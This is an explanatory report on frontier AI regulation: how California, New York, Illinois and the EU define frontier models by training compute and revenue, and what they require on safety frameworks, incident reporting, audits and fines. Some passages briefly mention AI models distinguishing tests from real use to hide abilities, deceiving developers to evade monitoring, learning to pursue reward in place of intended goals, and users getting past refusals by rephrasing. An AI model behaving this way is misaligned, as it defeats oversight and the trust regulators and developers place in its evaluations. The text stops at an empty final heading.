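# Frontier AI rules and general AI regulation: which rules apply to which systems

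## Rules for models and rules for uses

Frontier rules put extra duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which could threaten public safety. The rest of AI regulation applies to AI of any size, based on what people do with it or whom it harms. It covers hiring tools, credit decisions and medical devices, and includes many older laws written without AI in mind.

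The European Union combines both kinds of rules in one statute, the AI Act of 2024. The United States has no federal equivalent, and its frontier rules come from the states. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier statute. The same technology can fall under both kinds of rules. To see how, it helps to separate the model, the system built on it, and the use of that system.

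### From a model to a use

Software that sorts job applications illustrates the difference between a model, a system and a use. The model is a language model that its developer trained on a very large body of text. It consists of a long list of numbers (its parameters) and an architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. The model on its own is no help to a recruiter, so a software company pays for access to it and builds a CV-screening product. This product is the system, and it has a page for uploading applications, standing instructions on what to look for, and a screen that shows the candidates in ranked order. The use occurs when a retailer buys the system and decides with its help whom to interview for a warehouse job.

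The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives a more familiar example. It describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

EU law rests on the same distinction. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is an essential component of a system but does not become a system until somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's terms for the parties. A "provider" (in ordinary language, a developer) develops a model or a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. In the hiring example, the language-model company is the provider of a model, the software company is the provider of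 a system, and the retailer is a deployer. If the language-model company also sold its own CV-screening product, it would be a provider of both and would have the duties for models "in addition to those for AI systems", in the recital's words.

In practice the border between model and system is less clear than this. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 research papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and its near-synonyms, and 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions derive from those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which deliberately kept liability out of its wording. Legislators then used that wording to settle who is responsible for what.

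The gap matters when something goes wrong. In a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It placed no fault with the underlying model, because other components of the system had led the model to produce the material. A harder case would be a CV-screening firm that retrains a language model on its customers' past hiring decisions and ends up with discriminatory rankings. The cause may then lie in the model's own parameters, some of which the firm changed and most of which it received from somebody else. For today's systems, Sun and colleagues suggest treating the trained parameters and their architecture as the model, and the interface, configuration and any other components as belonging to the system. That division would show a court where to look, but it would not by itself settle the retraining case.

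### What a rule can attach to

A legislator can attach a duty to the model, the system or the use. A rule on the model might oblige its developer to test it for dangerous abilities before release, whatever customers later do with it. A rule on the system might require logs or a way for a human to step in. A rule on the use depends on what the employer is doing, and small differences can change which rules apply. The AI Act's "high-risk" category, for example, covers AI in certain sensitive areas, whatever the size of the underlying model. One language model could drive three hiring tools of which only one is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Employment* guidance, a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters is high-risk, but a tool that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy is not. A tool that schedules interviews falls within the field of recruitment but is exempt because it performs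 a narrow procedural task.

Frontier rules apply to the model or to the company that develops it, and often to both. California's frontier law, SB 53, covers models above a certain size and keeps its strictest duties for large developers. A committee analysis for the California Assembly described those the law covers as developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, contrasts this with Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with high-risk systems and how organisations deploy them.

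People who work on AI policy disagree about whether to regulate models or their uses. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) argues that governments should regulate use. Perault notes that no single law governs how manufacturers build computers, yet anyone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. The analogy works well when the person using the tool chooses to do harm. It is weaker when a model develops a tendency to deceive during training, a case Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A rule on an employer that uses the model would do little, since the employer has no practical way to detect the tendency.

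Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that rules on use are less burdensome than rules on models. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, which would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs. They read its definition of a decision as so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment simply for advertising a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm helps determine who sees it. The bill never became law, and a court might well have read it more narrowly. But their general point seems right, because far more organisations use AI than train frontier models, so a loosely drawn rule on use affects many more people. They also object to rules on models, chiefly because a system's risks now depend heavily on the software around the model and on the computing power available when it runs.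 They would prefer to regulate the large developer as a company, much as American law regulates banks.

### The 2023 proposal

Much of the argument for separate frontier rules goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper from July 2023 that is a proposal with no legal force. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, alongside academics, think-tank researchers and lawyers. According to a note on the title page, neither the individual authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it. People employed by the likely targets of regulation therefore helped to design the proposal. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns in general terms that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up with rules that favour the industry, and it calls for detailed input from academia and civil society before governments act on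 any of its ideas.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) defines frontier AI models as very capable foundation models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to seriously threaten public safety. A foundation model here is one trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

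The definition covers models that *could* have such capabilities, because many of the precautions Anderljung and colleagues had in mind have to start before anyone knows whether a model has them. It leaves out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. Researchers had by then directed a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it had produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought that existing law, amended where necessary, should deal with such cases, since somebody who sets out to build a dangerous narrow tool intends or at least foresees the harm, which makes liability easier to establish. They admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. Some of them would have preferred to define the frontier by whether a developer is trying to exceed existing capabilities, and they suggested an amount of training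 compute (the arithmetic that goes into training a model) as a rough first marker.

Anderljung and colleagues thought rules for sensitive sectors such as policing, health care and power supply were valuable but, on their own, likely to miss some of the most severe risks, and they gave three reasons.

Nobody can reliably predict what a new general-purpose model will be able to do. Some researchers call this the unexpected capabilities problem. Some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, appeared rather abruptly as models grew (researchers dispute how abrupt the jumps really are), and users keep discovering others after release. A rule for a handful of sectors cannot guard against someone outside those sectors using an ability that nobody had noticed.

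The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. Harm also depends on context the developer never sees, since a company and a propagandist may ask for much the same persuasive writing.

The proliferation problem is that people other than a model's developer can get hold of it and misuse it. Training a leading model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, while running one cost very little, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Copies also spread through open release, imitation or theft. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the parameters of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

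The hiring example shows how these reasons fit together. A law on recruitment tools protects applicants from unfair ranking. It doesn't require anyone to check whether the underlying language model could also guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that amateur is not an employer and would ignore employment rules.

Evidence since 2023 has mostly strengthened the case. The models on the market when Anderljung and colleagues wrote did not appear to have the dangerous capabilities they described. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by 2025 several developers were releasing models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The report also found that capabilities still sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide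 a dangerous ability until after release. Users can still sometimes extract harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, after its release.

The proposal's assumption that frontier models will remain expensive, leaving a regulator only a few developers to watch, looks more exposed. Anderljung and colleagues themselves said that if millions of people could build such models, governments would probably have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks. The same review describes cheap ways of passing abilities from a strong model to a smaller one, which cannot advance the frontier but do help others catch up with it. For now, the best models still come from a few very well-funded companies, so that part of the argument holds. But models at any given level of danger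 may not stay limited to a few developers indefinitely.

### One part of a wider portfolio

Anderljung and colleagues proposed frontier regulation as "one part of a broader policy portfolio" that would address the wide range of harms from AI as well as its benefits. They wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. Their proposal combined safety standards, reporting to regulators and enforcement, possibly with licences for the most dangerous activities. It targeted a small, resource-intensive part of AI development. Even models with the lowest of their four risk ratings would face restrictions from other AI regulation. They thought several of the proposed safety standards, including risk assessment and outside scrutiny, would also suit less capable models.

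They did not work out how the parts of the portfolio would fit together, and they listed the relation between frontier rules and other AI regulation among the practical details still to settle. Legislators acted before it was settled. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Principles to Rules* that the US, the UK and the EU were starting to regulate frontier AI, and that the open question was how. The AI Act, which the EU adopted that May, has its own frontier tier for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The American state laws came later.

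The frontier statutes cover a narrow range of harms. Maldonado observes that they define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and that they were not designed specifically to protect privacy or civil rights. Other laws protect against discrimination and data misuse, and they apply according to how people use a system. A company that trains a frontier model and also sells a CV-screening tool must therefore follow both sets of rules, while a small firm that sells only the screening tool may never be subject to the frontier rules. Both companies also need to know which other legal duties still apply alongside the frontier rules, and which safety standards make sense for ordinary AI systems as well as frontier models.

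## What makes a model count as frontier

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all start from training compute, the marker Anderljung and colleagues had suggested, and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and days. Using compute also avoids the need to agree on how capable the model is. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and it has become a worse one as developers have learned to train models more efficiently.

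### The state thresholds

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model, and New York and Illinois later copied its tests almost word for word. The model must be a foundation model, which means it has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A program that only predicts protein structures would presumably fail this test, however much computing went into it. The developer must also have used more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

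The remaining tests concern the company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A company therefore qualifies when it begins a run it plans to take past 10^26 operations, perhaps months before the model is finished. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework (a plan for finding and managing severe risks), apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

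The revenue test is crude in unusual cases because it counts revenue from any source but not investment. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would immediately owe the full set of duties, while a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales would owe only the lighter ones. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

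The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute to train, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from them (trained on the larger model's outputs) at a compute cost above $5 million. The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published, drops the cost tests and the distillation clause and adopts California's two numbers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two numbers.

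These laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, so a developer cannot avoid them by being based elsewhere. They do not cover businesses that only use other companies' models. In New York, this exclusion includes companies that license or host such models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The retailer and the CV-screening firm from the hiring example are therefore not frontier developers, even if the language model they use took far more than 10^26 operations to train.

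### Which training steps count

All three state laws count the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ...". Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards the model for good results, such as code that works. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by shortening the original run and finishing the training later.

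It is less clear whether the computing used to generate synthetic data counts. Developers often have one model write text or worked solutions and then train another model on them. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act expressly includes the computing used to generate such data, but the state definitions do not mention it. An attorney general could treat it as part of the original training run, and a developer could answer that a different model generated the data. The state definitions also do not mention abandoned trial runs or the precision of the arithmetic. Many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and an operation of either kind seems to count as one.

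Modified models are harder to classify. Suppose a firm downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. The total is above the threshold, but the firm contributed less than a thousandth of it. The California and New York laws refer to computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that the firm is not a frontier developer. The Illinois definition lacks that phrase. A draft from the Illinois General Assembly would have made an outside modifier who met the definition the developer of the modified version, in place of the original developer, but the enacted definition omits this clause.

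### The EU's lower line and its second route

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model is a "systemic-risk model", its name for the frontier tier, if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the EU adds no revenue test. A provider may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, the criteria it may consider under Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost and energy of training, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach. One marker of reach is having 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models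 that the numerical thresholds miss. None of the three American laws has an equivalent process, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the state definitions regardless of its capabilities.

| | Compute line | Revenue line for the heaviest duties | Way in below the compute line | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | above 10^26 | above $500 million | none | Legislature, on yearly advice |
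| New York | above 10^26 | above $500 million | none | Legislature, on yearly advice from 2028 |
| Illinois | above 10^26 | above $500 million | none | Legislature, on yearly advice from 2029 |
| EU | above 10^25 (presumption) | none | Commission designation | Commission |

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that maximum. The cluster then performs

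50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations a second.

At this rate, reaching 10^26 takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The same cluster reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just under six days. A company with 2,000 such chips would need about 145 days to reach 10^25 and almost four years to reach 10^26. So in practice, the state laws concern developers with very large clusters.

Suppose the developer with 50,000 chips stops its original run after 45 days, at about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the same machines would add 2.4 × 10^25, bringing the total just over the 10^26 threshold. Twelve days would leave it just under. If the developer did 12 days of reinforcement learning and also spent two days generating synthetic data, the model's status would depend on whether the compute used to generate that data counts, which the state definitions leave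 open.

### Why a fixed number drifts

A fixed threshold works well as long as 10^26 operations produce roughly the same capability from year to year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The requirement would fall below the EU threshold after roughly 15 months. After two years, the large cluster in the example would need about 39 hours to reach that capability, and the company with 2,000 chips would need 40 days.

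The sixfold figure is an estimate from past progress, and the result depends on it. At threefold a year, the same capability would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, slightly above the EU line. At either rate, the total would be far below the American line.

Rising budgets, by contrast, are expected to push more models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful now. A fixed threshold can therefore cover rich companies' models after they have become unremarkable, while missing models as dangerous as today's best that leaner developers build on much smaller budgets.

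The second problem has already occurred. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, many of the models used far less.

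In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with the same compute threshold, partly because smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The legislators who passed SB 53 acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. They did not mention the situation Kaplan disclosed, in which a leading company at the frontier has models that mostly fall below the threshold.

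### Duties that follow the model and duties that follow the developer

Kaplan's word "most" implies that at least one recent Claude model crossed 10^26. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California law, and a large one, because its 2025 revenue was far above $500 million. Whether a duty applies to a particular Claude model then depends on the duty's wording.

Most of the duties apply to individual models. In all three states, the rules on publishing a report at release, on safety frameworks and on reporting serious incidents cover a developer's "frontier models". The state laws impose none of these duties on Anthropic for a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, even if it is the best model in the world on its release date. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but these laws would let a less careful company in the same position publish nothing.

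California's frontier AI whistleblower protections depend on who developed the model, not on how much compute was used to train it. They are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, whose definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model of a frontier developer. An Anthropic employee who works on severe risks is therefore protected when reporting a danger from a smaller Claude model. An employee who reports the same danger at a company that has never started a 10^26-operation training run lacks this protection, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

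A company that has trained one frontier model may remain a frontier developer even if all its later models fall below the frontier threshold. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, and neither definition has an expiry date. The Illinois definition uses the present tense, "trains", so a company there could argue that it lost the status when it stopped training frontier models. All three states apply the revenue test afresh each year, so a developer can lose its "large" status and later regain it.

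The EU applies its systemic-risk tier to each model separately. A Claude model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would be a systemic-risk model in the EU but not a frontier model under California law. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations would enter the EU tier only if the Commission designated it, even if an earlier Claude model was above that threshold.

### Alternatives to a compute line

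California requires a yearly review of its definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria. The proposed replacements track capability better but generally do worse on at least one.

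A law could instead use capability scores. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. A score reflects gains from any source, so a rule based on it could have covered Claude models that advanced the frontier, even if their training compute was modest.

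If the threshold is a capability score, a developer would learn that its model was in the tier only after training it, too late for any duty that should apply during training. The scores may also be poor measures of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no good scale for AI capability exists, since one more point on a benchmark does not always represent the same amount of improvement, and every available measure captures something related to capability but different from it. Unequal steps matter less for law than for forecasting, because a legal threshold only needs to rank more dangerous models above less dangerous ones. The mismatch between score and capability is more serious, because a model could be mediocre overall and excellent at virology. A score threshold would also give developers a reason to make their models score badly.

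Pretraining loss is a newer candidate. It measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after its original training run and before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI published its record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), based on predictions of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for the industry to adopt the measure as a speed limit, to guard against AI systems that improve themselves without supervision. Unlike a compute count, loss reflects improvements in training methods, and a developer can track it during the run.

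Kaplan's reply, as IT之家 reports it, weakens the case for using loss alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss (about 0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3), but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a much better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily manipulate the loss figure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue reward instead of the intended goal. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the scores come from Anthropic, but bias alone is unlikely to account for gaps this large. The state laws at least count reinforcement learning in their compute totals.

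Kaplan would prefer to combine several measures, including capability benchmarks after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Only some could serve as thresholds, because a legislator who wants auditors or delays must still decide which companies need them.

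Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, would decide which models count as frontier by looking at the company that develops them. Anthropic's 2026 models show the appeal of this approach. A rule on large developers would cover all of a company's models, including efficient ones and those it uses only internally, and the company could not avoid the rule by stopping a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Spending and revenue are also easier to check than capability. California's whistleblower chapter already works partly in this way.

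Company-based rules miss a small newcomer with a dangerous model, and the risk of that grows as training becomes cheaper. They can also cover a large company whose AI work is harmless. Revenue is a poor guide to AI development, since a supermarket can earn far more than an AI start-up. The original RAISE Act used a better measure. According to Mondaq, it defined a large developer by its total spending on compute to train frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. The developer still needed at least one frontier model, either one trained with more than 10^26 operations or one distilled from such a model, so a company whose efficient models met neither condition would not have been covered.

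The least radical option is to keep compute as the measure and change the threshold. California has chosen to review its definition yearly, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The reviewing department can only advise, because legislators removed an earlier provision that let the Attorney General adjust the scope by regulation. This protects companies from sudden changes but makes corrections slow, in a field where a year may bring a sixfold change.

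People also disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, presents the review of the threshold as a safeguard against "scope creep", since more developers will cross 10^26 as computing becomes cheaper. That is a reason to raise it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may fall, which is a reason to lower it. If the frontier tier is meant to cover whichever developers are ahead at the time, the threshold should track the compute they use, but if it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

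A threshold that fell automatically would spare the Legislature a yearly debate, but it would soon reach much smaller developers. If it fell sixfold a year, it would be 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two years, and the company with 2,000 chips would cross it in 40 days. The revenue test would exempt such a company from the heaviest duties, but the company would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The right rate would also be hard to set in advance, because threefold and sixfold annual drops give very different results.

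The EU's combination of a compute threshold and a power to designate models looks better suited to the models Kaplan described than any single replacement for the threshold. Most developers can tell in advance whether they meet the threshold, and the regulator can still designate a capable model that falls below it. This leaves companies just below the threshold with some uncertainty, and the regulator needs enough expertise to use the power well. California could adopt something similar, since the department may recommend criteria based on capability as well as a new threshold.

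## What frontier developers must publish, report and have audited

Most frontier-tier duties are about disclosing information. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to a state agency. The EU requires similar work, but developers send more of the results to a regulator and publish fewer of them. No state act sets a safety test that a model must pass, so the developer's own plan serves much of the purpose that a technical standard would in other industries.

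### What the states mean by catastrophic risk

Nearly all the state duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the statute that SB 53 created, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following during that incident:

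- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Even at that scale, the definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. New York and Illinois copied the definition, and the Illinois General Assembly's text has the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

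A model that ran unsupervised, attacked a hospital network and caused 60 deaths would meet the definition. The definition would not cover age discrimination by a CV-screening tool built on a frontier model, even if the tool wrongly rejected 40,000 applicants and they lost more than $1 billion in wages between them. Lost wages are hard to describe as damage to property, nobody would have been killed or injured, and unfair ranking is not among the listed kinds of conduct, so the developer's safety plan would not have to mention the problem.

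If a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking essential medicine and the user dies, the single death is far below the threshold, and bad advice is not on the list. If the same advice killed 60 users over a year, a court would probably still treat the deaths as separate incidents.

### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also explain how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model parameters from theft, responds to incidents, and addresses the risk from using its models internally, including the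 chance that a model gets round human oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

The California Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but it found their reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. The main legal change is therefore that a company can now face a fine for departing from its own framework.

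New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. The version that the New York State Senate published requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework to the New York standard once New York's law takes effect.

### Reports at release and on internal use

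A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Smaller frontier developers need to include only their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the other steps they took under the framework, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put these in a model card or system card, the technical document many companies already publish with a model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies' claims easier to compare.

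These reports are due only when the developer makes the model available to a third party for use. A company can use a new model for its own research for months without publishing anything about it. The states address this gap by having large developers send a state agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a California developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. In New York, the regulator must agree to the alternative. Officials keep the summaries confidential, and public-records laws do not apply to them.

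New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company's contacts and major owners, which for a private company means anyone who owns at least 5%. Large developers share the cost of administering the law. The requirement resembles a licence, but the agency collects corporate details and a fee without judging whether the model is safe.

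### Reporting incidents

The state acts list four kinds of "critical safety incident" that any frontier developer must report, whatever its revenue:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
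- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Two of these require only one injured person, and deception requires no injury, so the duty to report can apply to events much smaller than a catastrophe. The chatbot death would be reportable if it resulted from a loss of control, a term the acts do not define.

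California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first report can be short, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain description. In New York, it goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can share it with other government bodies, including the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

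If hackers copy the parameters of a developer's newest model, none of the state acts requires a report unless the theft leads to death or injury, though governments would presumably want to know about it. For a theft discovered on 10 March 2027, the EU's code of practice for frontier developers would require a report by 15 March even if nobody had been hurt. If the hackers had already used the stolen model to injure someone, the deadline would be 13 March in New York and Illinois and 25 March in California.

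### Auditors and employees

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the National Law Review (2026). Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the developer can require that the review take place at the developer's offices and can restrict note-taking.

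The auditor then writes a signed report on whether the company substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules, where it departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The statute entitles these officials only to a version with the permitted redactions, although the National Law Review describes them as receiving the full report.

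In California and New York, developers only have to describe how they use outside evaluators. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that New York's legislators dropped audits and whistleblower protections from the final act.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The protection does not cover telling a journalist. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and brief officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report.

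Under the provisions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), if one of these employees shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can also order temporary protection and award legal fees. Illinois instead amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith, including those with no safety role.

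### Start dates and fines

California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois statute delays the framework and audit requirements until 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes only certain obligations as starting in 2028, whereas the National Law Review gives the 2028 date for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Under the statute, Illinois will spend 2027 requiring large developers to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require them to have, although California already does.

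| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| **Safety framework** | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
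| **Report on a new model** | Published by release | Published by release | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office by release |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Outside check** | Developer describes its use of evaluators | Developer describes its use of evaluators | Yearly audit | Outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
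| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's row for frameworks, reports, deadlines and outside checks is based on its code of practice. The AI Act itself states the duties more broadly, such as reporting serious incidents "without undue delay".

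For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be about $1.5 billion. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois would cost it at most $3 million, or 0.006% of its revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but the company might still worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and in all three states the fines for breaking the reporting and framework rules apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer faces no fine under the acts for failing to publish a transparency report or disclose an incident. As written, the acts leave smaller developers' compliance largely to goodwill, though an attorney general could perhaps rely on a more general law.

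### The EU's code of practice

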